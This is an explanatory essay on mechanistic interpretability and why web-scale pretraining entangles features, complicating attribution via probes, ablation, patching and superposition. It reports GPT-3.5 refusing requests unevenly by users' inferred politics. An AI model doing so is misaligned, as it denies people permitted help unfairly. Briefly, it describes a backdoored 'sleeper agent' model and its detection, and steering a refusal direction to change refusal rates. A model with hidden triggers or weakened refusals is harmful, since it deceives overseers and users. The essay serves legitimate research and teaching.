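# Why broad pretraining makes language model behaviour hard to attribute to internal components

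## What does it mean to explain a behaviour by a model's components?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next piece. The first and largest stage of training, called pretraining, uses a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The model predicts each next piece, and an optimisation procedure adjusts its parameters (often billions of numbers) to make the piece that actually followed more probable. Developers then usually fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as good answers to users' questions.

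The training procedure does not assign functions to parts of the network. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Researchers in this field try to find out what a trained model has learned by studying its activations (the numbers it computes internally) and the parameters that produce them. A typical result is an attribution, which is a claim that a particular part of the network produces a particular behaviour.

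Broad pretraining makes it hard to attribute a model's behaviour to particular components. A model trained on web text learns French verbs, chemistry, politeness and Python from one stream of examples, with one set of parameters. A component that matters for one behaviour can therefore matter for several others. A component can also seem to matter for a behaviour when it actually responds to something that often appears alongside that behaviour in text. To judge an attribution, one has to know what the components are and what it means to say that a component produces a behaviour.

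### From text to prediction

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Pretraining then minimises the average surprise at each next token,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $T$ is the number of predictions. If the model gave the true next token a probability of 0.5, that position adds about 0.69 to the sum; at a probability of 0.01 it adds about 4.6. A better guess lowers the loss in the same way whether grammar, a fact about chemistry or the writer's tone made the token predictable.

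Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer looks up a vector for each token, its embedding, which typically has thousands of entries. That vector starts off the residual stream, a running vector at each position that every later part of the network reads from and adds to. Each layer $\ell$ makes two additions, one from an attention module and one from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP):

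$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) compares the residual stream to a shared memory because layers add to it without overwriting it.

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention module contains several heads that work in parallel. A head computes a query vector at the current position and a key and a value vector at each position it can attend to. The match between query and key determines the weights, $A = \mathrm{softmax}(Q^\top K/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})$, and the head writes the weighted sum of the values, after one more matrix multiplication, into the stream at the current position. A head therefore has two separable functions, selecting which positions to read from and copying information from them. An MLP works on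 each position alone. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where the first matrix projects the stream into a larger space whose coordinates are the neurons, the nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate separately, and the second matrix projects the result back. Barez and colleagues associate MLPs with transforming information and retrieving facts.

At the end, the unembedding matrix turns the last vector of the stream into one score per vocabulary item, its logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Since the stream is a sum, each logit is a sum too. If $u$ is the unembedding vector for the token "Paris", its score is

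$$u^\top h_L = u^\top h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left( u^\top \mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + u^\top \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k) \right).$$

If we treat the transformer's normalisation steps, which rescale the stream, as fixed for a given input, we can calculate how much each head and MLP adds directly to the score for "Paris". This is the simplest attribution available, but it misses indirect effects. A head in layer 3 may add almost nothing to the score itself and still matter a great deal because an MLP in layer 20 uses its output. The calculation also covers only one token on one prompt, which is far from enough to explain a behaviour.

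### Neurons, features and directions

The architecture divides a model into neurons, heads and layers, but these parts make poor units of explanation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that single neurons and heads are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input, and that some representations may spread across several layers.

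Many researchers therefore work with features. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as "this text is in French" or "the user is asking for something dangerous", and researchers usually take it to be a direction in the space of activations. On that assumption, an activation is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions, $h \approx \sum_i a_i \phi_i$, and the projection $\phi_i^\top h$ estimates how strongly feature $i$ is present. Barez and colleagues regard this as an approximation that holds in some settings, since some concepts seem to need a curved surface or several dimensions. Researchers also define the word "feature" differently. Barez and colleagues require a feature to predict a concept and to causally affect the behaviour that goes with it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026)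 counts any subspace of the (possibly transformed) activations as a feature and leaves its meaning to be determined by experiment. Two teams that each report an "honesty feature" may therefore not have run the same tests.

To find features without deciding in advance what to look for, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rewrites activations using a large learned dictionary. It has an encoding step and a decoding step:

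$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The sparse code $z$ has several times as many entries as $h$, and on any one token nearly all of them are zero. Entry $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 ,$$

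averaged over many activations. The first term penalises bad reconstructions, the second penalises activity in the code, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. Counting the active features would be the more natural penalty, but the count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent could not use it. Researchers also hold each decoder column at length one. Otherwise the SAE could shrink every entry of $z$ and lengthen the columns to match, which would cut the penalty and leave just as many features active. A common variant drops the penalty and simply keeps the $k$ largest entries for each activation; Barez and colleagues cite values of $k$ from 32 to 150.

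A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives each feature a numerical activation but no label. A person or another language model writes the feature's description after reading the passages on which it is most active. Researchers disagree about whether the features described this way are units the model itself uses.

One way to check a direction is to push on it. Steering adds a multiple of a direction $d$ to the activations while the model runs:

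$$h' = h + \alpha d .$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. The direction may be a decoder column from an SAE, or the difference between the average activation on prompts the model refuses and the average on similar prompts it answers. Steering along such a refusal direction strongly changes how often models refuse, but Barez and colleagues caution that the direction may not be the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

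### Circuits and attribution graphs

Features describe what a model represents at one place in the network. A circuit is a subset of the model's components, and the connections between them, that a researcher claims carries out a behaviour.

The standard example involves two attention heads. Suppose a text mentions "Mrs Okafor" and, some lines later, "Mrs" again. A head in an early layer copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of "Okafor" records that "Mrs" came just before it. At the second "Mrs", a head in a later layer, called an induction head, attends to the position with that record and raises the score of "Okafor" as the next token. In small attention-only models, removing induction heads damages the ability to continue repeated patterns. The same principle holds in larger models, but more components are involved.

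An MLP node in such a diagram is much harder to read than a head because an MLP does many things at once. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) proposed replacing the MLPs with a more readable cross-layer transcoder. This resembles an SAE, except that it learns to predict the MLPs' outputs from their inputs. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The original model with transcoders in place of its MLPs is called a "replacement model".

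Researchers build an attribution graph from a run of the replacement model on a single prompt. In *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for building these graphs, the graph records the direct effect of every active feature, input token and error node on the other active features and on the output scores. Error nodes represent whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. For instance, a graph might show that the token "Texas" activates a feature for the state, which together with a feature for capitals raises the score of "Austin". Researchers then prune the graph and group its nodes until a person can follow it.

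The method behind these graphs copies the attention patterns from the original run, so a graph cannot explain why a head attended where it did. The method also adds corrections at each layer that make the replacement model match the original exactly on that prompt. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it provides little evidence for the graph. Barez and colleagues report a more informative comparison for the 18-layer model of *Circuit Tracing*. When transcoders completely replaced the MLPs, the replacement's top prediction agreed with the original's on only about 50% of prompts from the Pile, a public collection of training text. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) accordingly describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps. Better evidence comes from setting a feature to a chosen value and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

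### What an attribution claims, and how to test it

The claim "this component produces refusals" could mean several things, each of which needs different evidence. It could mean that the component's activation correlates with refusing, that changing the component changes how often the model refuses, or that the component accounts for refusals across some stated range of inputs.

Joshi and colleagues sort interpretability claims by computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, which separates association, intervention and counterfactuals. They argue that evidence for a lower level does not justify a claim at a higher one. In a pilot study, they annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than their methods justified. They judged each claim's strength by verbs such as "encodes" or "mediates", which some authors may use loosely by convention,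 so the figure measures ambiguous wording more than false results.

The usual test for correlation is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations: $\hat y = g(Wh + b)$. If a probe predicts from layer 15 whether the model will refuse, then refusal is decodable at that layer, but later layers may never use that information. The probe may also have picked up something that accompanies refusal, such as violent vocabulary, and a flexible enough probe can fit noise. To guard against fitting noise, researchers train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and report how much better it does on the real ones.

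Correlation is sometimes enough. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. A simple linear detector separated triggered from normal inputs almost perfectly (over 99% on a scale where chance is 50%), although the examples used to build it contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. The detector is impressive as an alarm, but it doesn't show how the model computes the misbehaviour.

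To show that changing a component changes the behaviour, one has to intervene. Ablation removes a component's activation or replaces it, with zero, with its average, or with its value on some other input. To ablate a single direction $w$, one subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w .$$

If disabling a component makes a model refuse less often, the component mattered for refusals on the prompts tested. The model may still have been using the component even if the refusal rate doesn't change, because another pathway can supply the same information.

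Activation patching replaces an activation with the one from a contrasting prompt. Suppose the measure $M$ is the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome". On a prompt about the capital of France it is +4, and on the same prompt about Italy it is −4. A researcher runs the Italian prompt but inserts one head's activation from the French run, and $M$ comes out at +2. The patch has recovered

$$\frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{Italy}}}{M_{\text{France}} - M_{\text{Italy}}} = \frac{2-(-4)}{4-(-4)} = 0.75$$

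of the difference. (The ratio can exceed 1 or fall below 0, and it becomes unstable when the two prompts give similar scores.) Joshi and colleagues read results of this kind, and steering results too, as the discovery of a control handle: intervening here is enough to shift the output. That this is *the* mechanism does not follow, because several circuits may do the same job.

The strongest claim is that a component or circuit accounts for a behaviour. The main test of this claim is faithfulness, which measures how well the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when the rest of the model is removed or replaced. Many researchers call a circuit faithful only if ablating it also destroys the behaviour. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in behaviour, and components outside it may handle the unusual cases.

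A circuit that accounts for 80% of a behaviour on average might account for four fifths of it on every prompt, or for all of it on four prompts in five and none on the fifth. For this reason Barez and colleagues also propose reporting coverage, the share of inputs on which intervening on the component has more than some minimum effect. Coverage depends on which inputs are tested. A head that accounts for refusals of English requests about weapons may do nothing when the same request is written in Swahili or inside a code comment. Because a broadly trained model can take all of these as input, a claim about a component can hardly be tested unless it states the range of inputs it covers.

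The opposite check is specificity, the share of the component's total effect that falls on the behaviour in question. If ablating a head lowers performance by 0.5 on refusals, 0.3 on arithmetic and 0.2 on translation, half of the measured effect is specific to refusals. A researcher who had tested only refusals and arithmetic would have reported a specificity of 0.63. Because a model can do thousands of things, the result depends heavily on which behaviours the researcher chooses for comparison.

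### Three things "entangled" can mean

Researchers often call two concepts entangled when an intervention on one disturbs the other. The term covers at least three situations, which call for different responses.

Two properties can be correlated in the training text. For example, nearly all French recipes on the web might use grams and nearly all English ones cups. The model might still have separate features for French and for metric units, with perpendicular directions, but a probe for metric units trained on ordinary recipes may well detect French instead. Researchers can address this by writing recipes that break the pattern, such as French ones in cups. Joshi and colleagues make the general point, using sentiment and topic as their example, that testing whether a model treats two properties separately requires inputs in which one changes and the other stays the same.

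Two behaviours can also depend on the same feature. Suppose one feature for formal register contributes to both polite refusals and contract drafting. Ablating it would make refusals blunter and contracts more casual. Better prompts would not separate the two effects, because the model uses the same feature for both, so the side effect is an accurate finding about how the model works.

Finally, a model can store two unrelated features in overlapping directions. This happens when it represents more features than its activations have dimensions (superposition), so that the directions cannot all be perpendicular. Imagine a feature for chess with direction $d$ and one for Portuguese with direction $g$, both of length one, and an overlap $g^\top d = 0.2$. Steering towards chess with $\alpha = 10$ changes the reading for Portuguese as well:

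$$g^\top (h + \alpha d) = g^\top h + \alpha\, g^\top d = g^\top h + 2 .$$

If steering along $d$ raises the reading for Portuguese enough to affect later layers, a few Portuguese words may appear in the commentary on the game, even though the training text never linked the two subjects and no feature serves both. This effect is called interference. A researcher who knows both directions can cancel it by steering along $d - 0.2\,g$ instead, which leaves the reading for Portuguese unchanged. If one feature served both subjects, this correction would not be possible because there would be no separate Portuguese direction to subtract.

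## How do correlations in web text become overlapping representations?

Web pages rarely differ in only one respect. A court judgment has a legal subject, a formal register and a lawyer as its author. A forum thread about a football club has its own slang, a link to a particular region and often a political leaning. A model can use any of these correlations to predict the next token.

Such correlations make attribution harder in two ways. On ordinary text, they make it hard to tell which of two properties a component responds to. They also affect which directions the model learns for features, so properties that occur together in text can have overlapping representations.

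### What occurs together in the corpus

Even the language of a corpus is less uniform than its label suggests. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, examined common "English" pretraining corpora and found a good deal of text in other languages. A share below 1%, which is within the error rate of a strong language classifier, still comes to hundreds of millions of tokens in a large corpus. How well the models performed in another language correlated strongly with how much of that language they had seen. If an "English" model can answer in French, a researcher has to consider plain exposure to French before crediting a component that works independently of language. (How far languages share features is a separate question.)

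*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) shows that names also occur together, and counts how often. The researchers searched about two trillion tokens of training text for some 10,000 names and terms, and recorded each time two of them appeared in the same training sequence. "Miles Davis" and "trumpet", for example, appeared together 2,128 times. The researchers also had to drop one relation from their test set, the continent on which a landmark stands, because the answer was Antarctica in 74% of cases. A model could do well on that relation by always answering "Antarctica", without learning anything about individual landmarks.

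Opinions correlate with details that few people would call political. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, gave GPT-3.5, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, a short biography of an invented user followed by a request that it refused only some of the time. When the biography stated the user's politics, the model was more likely to refuse requests that leaned the other way. It refused 44% of conservative-leaning requests from conservative users and 76% of the same requests from liberal users. For liberal-leaning requests, the rates were 68% for conservatives and 40% for liberals.

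The researchers then replaced the stated politics with support for a National Football League team. For each invented fan, they correlated the model's refusal rates across requests with the average rates for declared conservatives and with those for declared liberals. They subtracted the second correlation from the first to score how much the model treated the fan like a conservative. Across teams, this score rose with the conservatism of the real fan base (ρ = 0.42, p = 0.02). Region alone does not seem to explain this. In the talk *Rules for Understanding Language Models*, Saphra points out that New York and Los Angeles have two teams each. The fan bases of New York's Giants and Jets have somewhat different politics, and the refusals roughly reflected the difference.

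The correlation of 0.42 is real but accounts for only about 18% of the variation between teams. ChatGPT also wrote the biographies, and each one included details besides the team, such as where the fan grew up. Li and colleagues treat the biographies as a record of the model's associations and warn that they do not represent real groups. Because GPT-3.5 is a closed model, they could not trace the pattern to an internal component or tell whether it came from pretraining, later training on human feedback or a separate filter.

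### Why correlated causes are hard to separate

Suppose a researcher has access to the activations and wants to know whether a component responds to legal subject matter or to formal register. She scores $n$ passages on both properties, scales each score to mean 0 and variance 1, and fits the component's activation $y$ as

$$y = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \varepsilon ,$$

where $x_1$ is legal content, $x_2$ is formality and $\varepsilon$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If the two scores have correlation $\rho$, the variance of her estimate of either effect is

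$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta_1) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

The second factor is 1 when the properties are uncorrelated, about 5 at $\rho = 0.9$, and about 50 at $\rho = 0.99$. At $\rho = 0.99$, she would therefore need about 50 times as many passages to estimate the effect as precisely as she could with uncorrelated properties.

If legal subject matter and formal language are each present in half of the passages, a correlation of 0.9 means that the two labels disagree on 5% of the passages, and a correlation of 0.99 means that they disagree on 0.5%. Only the legal texts in casual language and the formal texts on other subjects can separate the two effects. At a correlation of 0.99, a sample of 1,000 passages contains only five such texts, so estimates of the separate effects are imprecise.

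The combined effect $\beta_1 + \beta_2$, by contrast, is easy to estimate. At $\rho = 0.99$, the variance of the estimated difference between the effects is 199 times the variance of their estimated sum. The researcher can therefore predict the component's activation on new passages of the same kind very well without knowing which property it tracks.

The problem is worse if she records only formality, because her estimate of its effect then converges on $\beta_2 + \rho\beta_1$. A component that responds to legal content with strength 1 and doesn't respond to formality would appear to have a formality effect of 0.99. Collecting more data would make this estimate more precise without correcting it.

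A similar problem arises during training. In a linear model with one weight per property, both starting at zero, gradient descent learns the sum of the two weights at a rate proportional to $1+\rho$ and their difference at a rate proportional to $1-\rho$. At $\rho = 0.99$ the first rate is again 199 times the second. If the target depends only on legal content, both weights quickly rise to about one half, and much later the weight on legal content approaches 1 while the weight on formality falls back towards 0. A researcher who inspected the model in between would correctly find that it uses both properties. A transformer is far from linear, so the number 199 does not carry over, but the training signal for separating nearly interchangeable properties is similarly weak.

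More text helps a model represent correlated features separately only if it breaks the correlation. Saphra gives the example of leopard print. If the pattern appears only on leopards in the training data, representing it separately from the animal has little benefit. In a small experiment on objects with properties such as "shiny" and "blue", she and her colleagues found that generalisation depended on the number of different contexts in which a property appeared, not on its total number of appearances.

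### Breaking the correlation by intervention

An intervention helps because the researcher sets the value of one property. If she makes half of the passages formal at random, formality is no longer correlated with legal content in her sample, so $\rho$ is zero and the extra factor in the variance disappears. She can intervene on the text, by rewriting a court judgment as a chat between friends, or on the activations, by steering or ablating one direction. Rewriting usually changes vocabulary and sentence length along with the register. Editing the activations is more selective, but it can put the model in a state that ordinary text rarely produces.

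A calculation shows how unusual such a state can be. Suppose two features have roughly normal activations, scaled to variance 1, with correlation $\rho = 0.99$. Their difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2(1-\rho)} \approx 0.14$. Now suppose an edit raises one feature to one standard deviation above its average while the other stays one standard deviation below. Neither value is unusual by itself, but the difference between them is 2, about 14 times its standard deviation. At $\rho = 0.9$ it would be about 4.5 times. A stronger correlation gives the researcher more need to intervene, but it also means the intervention produces a combination further from those the later layers were trained on.

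Work on adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately changed by a small amount to make a classifier give the wrong answer, suggests that such combinations can matter. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that natural inputs activate few features at once, which keeps interference manageable, but an attacker can activate features in combinations that natural data never produce. In one of their image classifiers, the change that made the network label a truck as a car also lowered its score for "horse" and raised its score for "ship". The overlaps between the class directions predicted this pattern of side effects. The correlation between predicted and observed side effects was 0.89 when the network had to pass ten classes through two dimensions, and 0.16 when it had ten dimensions.

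These attacks targeted the inputs of image classifiers, so they provide little evidence about how often editing a language model's activations gives misleading results. They do give a reason to distrust large edits. A value copied from a real prompt is at least one the feature can take, but the edit may still combine it with other activations that never accompany it in real text.

### Three features in two dimensions

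The side effects come from superposition. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with three colours that have to share a plane. Red gets the direction $(1, 0)$, green $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and blue $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. Each direction has length 1 and is at 120° to the other two, so the dot product of any two is $\cos 120° = -0.5$.

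A colour's stored vector is the sum of the directions of its active features. The reading for a feature is the dot product of that vector with the feature's direction, and a ReLU sets negative readings to zero.

| Active features (each at strength 1) | Stored vector | Readings for red, green, blue | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
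| Red, green and blue | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Recovery is perfect when one feature is active. When two are equally active, the right features are recovered at half strength, and when all three are equally active, the vectors cancel and nothing can be recovered. Different colours can also share a vector. A dark red with strengths $(\tfrac13, 0, 0)$ and a salmon with strengths $(1, \tfrac23, \tfrac23)$ are both stored as $(\tfrac13, 0)$. If at most two features are ever active, each stored vector corresponds to only one colour.

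Rare, independent features satisfy that condition nearly all the time. If each of the three is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active at once on about 0.03% of inputs. But if green is active on nine out of ten inputs where red is active, red's reading is usually half strength.

Ablating one feature in this plane can raise the reading of another. When red and green are both active, green has a reading of 0.5. Removing the part of the vector that lies along red leaves $(0, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, and the reading for green rises to 0.75. The increase comes only from the obtuse angle between the two directions, but an observer might wrongly conclude that the model has a mechanism by which red inhibits green.

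Large models have far more room. Stevinson and colleagues give the example of Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions but must supply scores for more than 128,000 tokens. For $n$ directions of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, the largest overlap, positive or negative, must be at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)}} .$$

The triangle of colours meets this bound exactly, at 0.5. For 128,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the bound is only about 0.015, but many small overlaps can add up. If 50 other features are active at strength 1 and each overlaps with the feature of interest by 0.015, the total error is about 0.1 when the overlaps have random signs and 0.75 when they all have the same sign.

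Which features are active together therefore matters a great deal. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a version of this for features that are either on or off. If the active set is random, which it is not in real text, a suitable arrangement in $d$ dimensions lets one identify the active features even when their number grows as $d/\log n$. They also prove that some arrangements allow recovery of every possible active set, but in those arrangements the number of active features could grow only as $\sqrt d$.

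Two features can have an overlap of −0.5 for different reasons. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) place rock, paper and scissors in the same triangle, and heads and tails on a separate axis perpendicular to it. The three hand signs share a plane because the rules of the game relate them, and a decomposition into five independent directions loses that relation. They call this structural interference. Two subjects that almost never appear together, such as marine biology and abstract algebra, might share dimensions only because this saves space, which they call incidental interference.

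### When interference helps

The best-known account of superposition treats interference mainly as noise. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained a small network to compress a list of features $x$ into fewer dimensions and rebuild it as

$$\hat x = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b),$$

where column $i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $b$ is a vector of learned offsets. In the main setting the features were sparse and independent. The network learned to spread the directions out, as in the triangle, and to use slightly negative offsets, so that small accidental readings fell below zero and the ReLU removed them. Elhage and colleagues also tried features correlated in pairs, but text has far richer patterns than pairs.

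Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, gave a network of the same form real text. They split a collection of Wikipedia articles into blocks and recorded which of the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out the likes of "the" and "of", occurred in each block. Every word thus became a feature with a known value of 0 or 1. The network had to squeeze these lists into a few hundred or a thousand dimensions and rebuild them. The rebuilt value of word $i$ is

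$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j\ne i} (w_i^\top w_j)\, f_j + b_i\Big).$$

The first term is the word's own signal, and the sum is interference from the other words in the block. This interference can help the network rebuild a word, as it usually did for "Christmas". Given "Christmas" alone, the network returned 0.2, where the correct answer is 1. In real blocks, words such as "December" and "day" supplied much of the remaining 0.8, and interference improved the result in 81% of the validation samples that contained "Christmas".

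In a made-up example, the signal from "Christmas" itself is 0.8 and its offset is −0.6, so the output is 0.2 when the word appears alone. "December" and "day" each contribute 0.3. When all three words are present, the output is $0.8 + 0.3 + 0.3 - 0.6 = 0.8$. When only "December" and "day" are present, the sum is zero, so the output does not falsely indicate "Christmas". The ReLU still filters out false positives, as in the 2022 model, but the overlap now also provides evidence that the word is present.

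When dimensions are scarce, training can favour this arrangement because it needs smaller weights. To rebuild each word separately and filter out the rest, the network needs directions of length about 1, so the squared weights sum to roughly the number of words, here 10,000. If the words vary together closely enough to fit into $m$ shared dimensions, a projection onto those dimensions needs squared weights that sum only to $m$. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, therefore favours the projection. In line with this, Prieto and colleagues found clusters of related words when they compressed the text into 200 dimensions, weaker clusters at 800, and stronger ones again when they added weight decay.

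Correlations between words can arrange their representations in a recognisable shape. In the Wikipedia text, "January" occurs with "February" and "December" more often than with "August", and the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order. The directions for "Christmas" and "summer" lined up with those of the months they fall in. Researchers had earlier found circles of months in real language models, which the account of interference as noise does not predict. However, a circle does not prove that correlations produced it. A network that learns addition on a clock face also forms one because it uses sines and cosines to compute the sum, even though its inputs are uncorrelated.

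A network that reconstructs lists of words is very different from a language model. Prieto and colleagues found the same clusters and the same circle in a two-layer transformer, but they had trained it to list the words it had seen so far, not to predict the next one. They have shown that training can turn correlation into useful overlap, but it is still unknown how much of the overlap in a large model arises this way.

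### Counting only the overlaps that occur

If the effect of an overlap depends on the company a feature keeps, the angle between two directions is an incomplete measure. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, define the effective interference between features $i$ and $j$ as

$$I_{ij} = (d_i^\top d_j)\;\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j] = (d_i^\top d_j)\,\pi_{ij}\,M_{ij},$$

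where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $z_i$ its strength on a given input. The factor $\pi_{ij}$ is the share of inputs on which both features are active, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their strengths on those inputs. A positive value means that the two contributions reinforce each other, and a negative one that they partly cancel.

With this weighting, a pair of features with a small overlap can matter more than a pair with a large one, so looking only at angles can be misleading. Suppose two features have an overlap of 0.5 and are active together on one token in 1,000, while two others have an overlap of 0.05 and are active together on one token in five. If $M_{ij}$ is 4 for both pairs, the effective interference is 0.002 for the first pair and 0.04 for the second.

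Costa and Tolooshams measured effective interference in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the activations of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Because features overlap, the squared length of a reconstruction is the sum of each feature's contribution plus a cross-term for every pair. In SAEs with separate encoder and decoder weights, the magnitudes of the cross-terms added up to about 40–50% of the total, and 15–25% remained after positive and negative terms cancelled. During training, the overall overlap between feature directions rose, but effective interference fell from its peak because the SAEs mainly separated features that were active together.

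Those figures describe features an SAE has learned, which may not be the ones the model uses. Different SAE designs also produced different amounts of interference from the same activations. Costa and Tolooshams warn that a positive sign does not show that an interaction improves the reconstruction or has any causal role in the model's behaviour.

### Does the same data give the same geometry?

When data are correlated, the overlaps are less likely to be accidents of one training run that would change if the model were retrained from a new random start. Stevinson and colleagues trained toy classifiers that had to represent many classes in few dimensions, under three conditions. In the first, the inputs were independent, and in the second, each input had a partner that became active with it. In the third, the classes were arranged in a circle, much like the months, and neighbours tended to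 be active together. For each condition, the team trained ten models that differed only in their random seed, measured the overlap between every pair of class directions in each model, and correlated these overlaps across models.

| Correlation in the training data | 6 classes in 2 dimensions | 30 classes in 10 dimensions | 90 classes in 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
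| In pairs | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Around a circle | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Attacks designed for one model worked on another in 5% of cases with independent data, in 33% with paired data and in 98% with data correlated around the circle. In image classifiers trained on real photographs, the overlaps between classes also agreed across seeds, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.99.

The experiments did not include language models, but many features in web text are correlated at once. If the result carries over to language models, an interpretability finding would be more likely to hold in a second model trained on similar text. Replication across seeds would also be weak evidence that a direction represents only one thing, because if the corpus makes "December" and "Christmas" overlap, they will overlap in every model trained on it.

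The two studies share several authors but disagree about the direction of the effect. Stevinson and colleagues found that features that are often active together move apart to avoid interference, and the paired features in their toy models became perpendicular. Prieto and colleagues found that such features move together. The difference in tasks may explain much of the disagreement. Overlap can help a network identify which words are present, because "December" is evidence for "Christmas", but it causes errors when the network has to compare the evidence for two classes, because evidence for one also counts towards the other. Predicting the next token involves both kinds of problem, so we should probably expect both arrangements in the same model.

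### Common facts and rare ones

The corpus also affects whether a simple direction exists at all. Merullo and colleagues studied 25 factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. A model computes "Paris" from "France" through many nonlinear layers. For some relations, a single linear formula imitates the whole computation. If $s$ is the activation for the subject in a middle layer and $o$ the final activation from which the model predicts the answer, then

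$$o \approx W s + b ,$$

with the same $W$ and $b$ for every country. The researchers estimated $W$ and $b$ from eight examples of each relation. They then used the formula to edit the subject's activation and counted how often the model gave the intended new answer, such as "guitar" in place of "trumpet" for Miles Davis. The success rate served as their measure of quality.

The quality of a relation's linear formula rose with the logarithm of how often its subjects and objects occurred together in the training text, with a correlation of 0.82. Average success exceeded 90% once the relation's average count passed a threshold of 1,097 joint occurrences for GPT-J (6 billion parameters), 1,998 for OLMo-7B and 4,447 for the smaller OLMo-1B. This held regardless of when in training the model reached the threshold. After only 41 billion tokens, relations with high enough counts were very likely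 to have a good linear formula.

Merullo and colleagues did not retrain a model with altered counts, so their study also has a collinearity problem. The quality of a relation's formula correlated highly with the model's accuracy on that relation, and frequent relations may be simpler in other respects. Some relations below the threshold also had good formulas. Still, the pattern fits what Prieto and colleagues found in their word lists. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members were too rare to get nearly independent dimensions. The network could barely rebuild these words alone, but it did fairly well when related words were present. Even words that it rebuilt badly in context formed sensible clusters, so a word's direction may be close to those of related words and still carry little information about the word itself.

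Researchers who test a method on capitals and famous musicians are therefore testing it where a simple direction is most likely to exist. According to earlier work that Merullo and colleagues cite, a linear formula worked in over 80% of cases for countries and their largest cities, but in under 30% for stars and their constellations. A method that works on the first relation may fail on the second even when researchers apply it correctly.

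### What a direction's reading depends on

When directions overlap, the reading of one feature includes a share of all the others. For directions $v_i$ of length 1 and strengths $a_i$, Stevinson and colleagues write the reading of feature $j$ as

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \,(v_j^\top v_i).$$

A direction can be highly active because the feature it represents is present, or because several features that usually occur with that feature are present. Someone who labels the direction by reading the passages where it is most active will see these features together, so the label may not fit a passage where only one of them appears.

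It is just as hard to divide credit for the output among the input words. In the made-up example, the network returned 0.8 for "Christmas" when "December" and "day" were also present. Removing "Christmas" from the input lowers this by 0.8, and removing either "December" or "day" lowers it by 0.3. The three effects sum to 1.4, which is more than the whole output. Each measurement is correct, but it applies only when the other two words are present.

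Removing the overlap can also be a mistake. If chess and Portuguese overlap by accident, a researcher who steers towards chess can subtract the Portuguese part and lose nothing. But removing what "December" contributes to "Christmas" disables part of how the network recognises Christmas in ordinary text.

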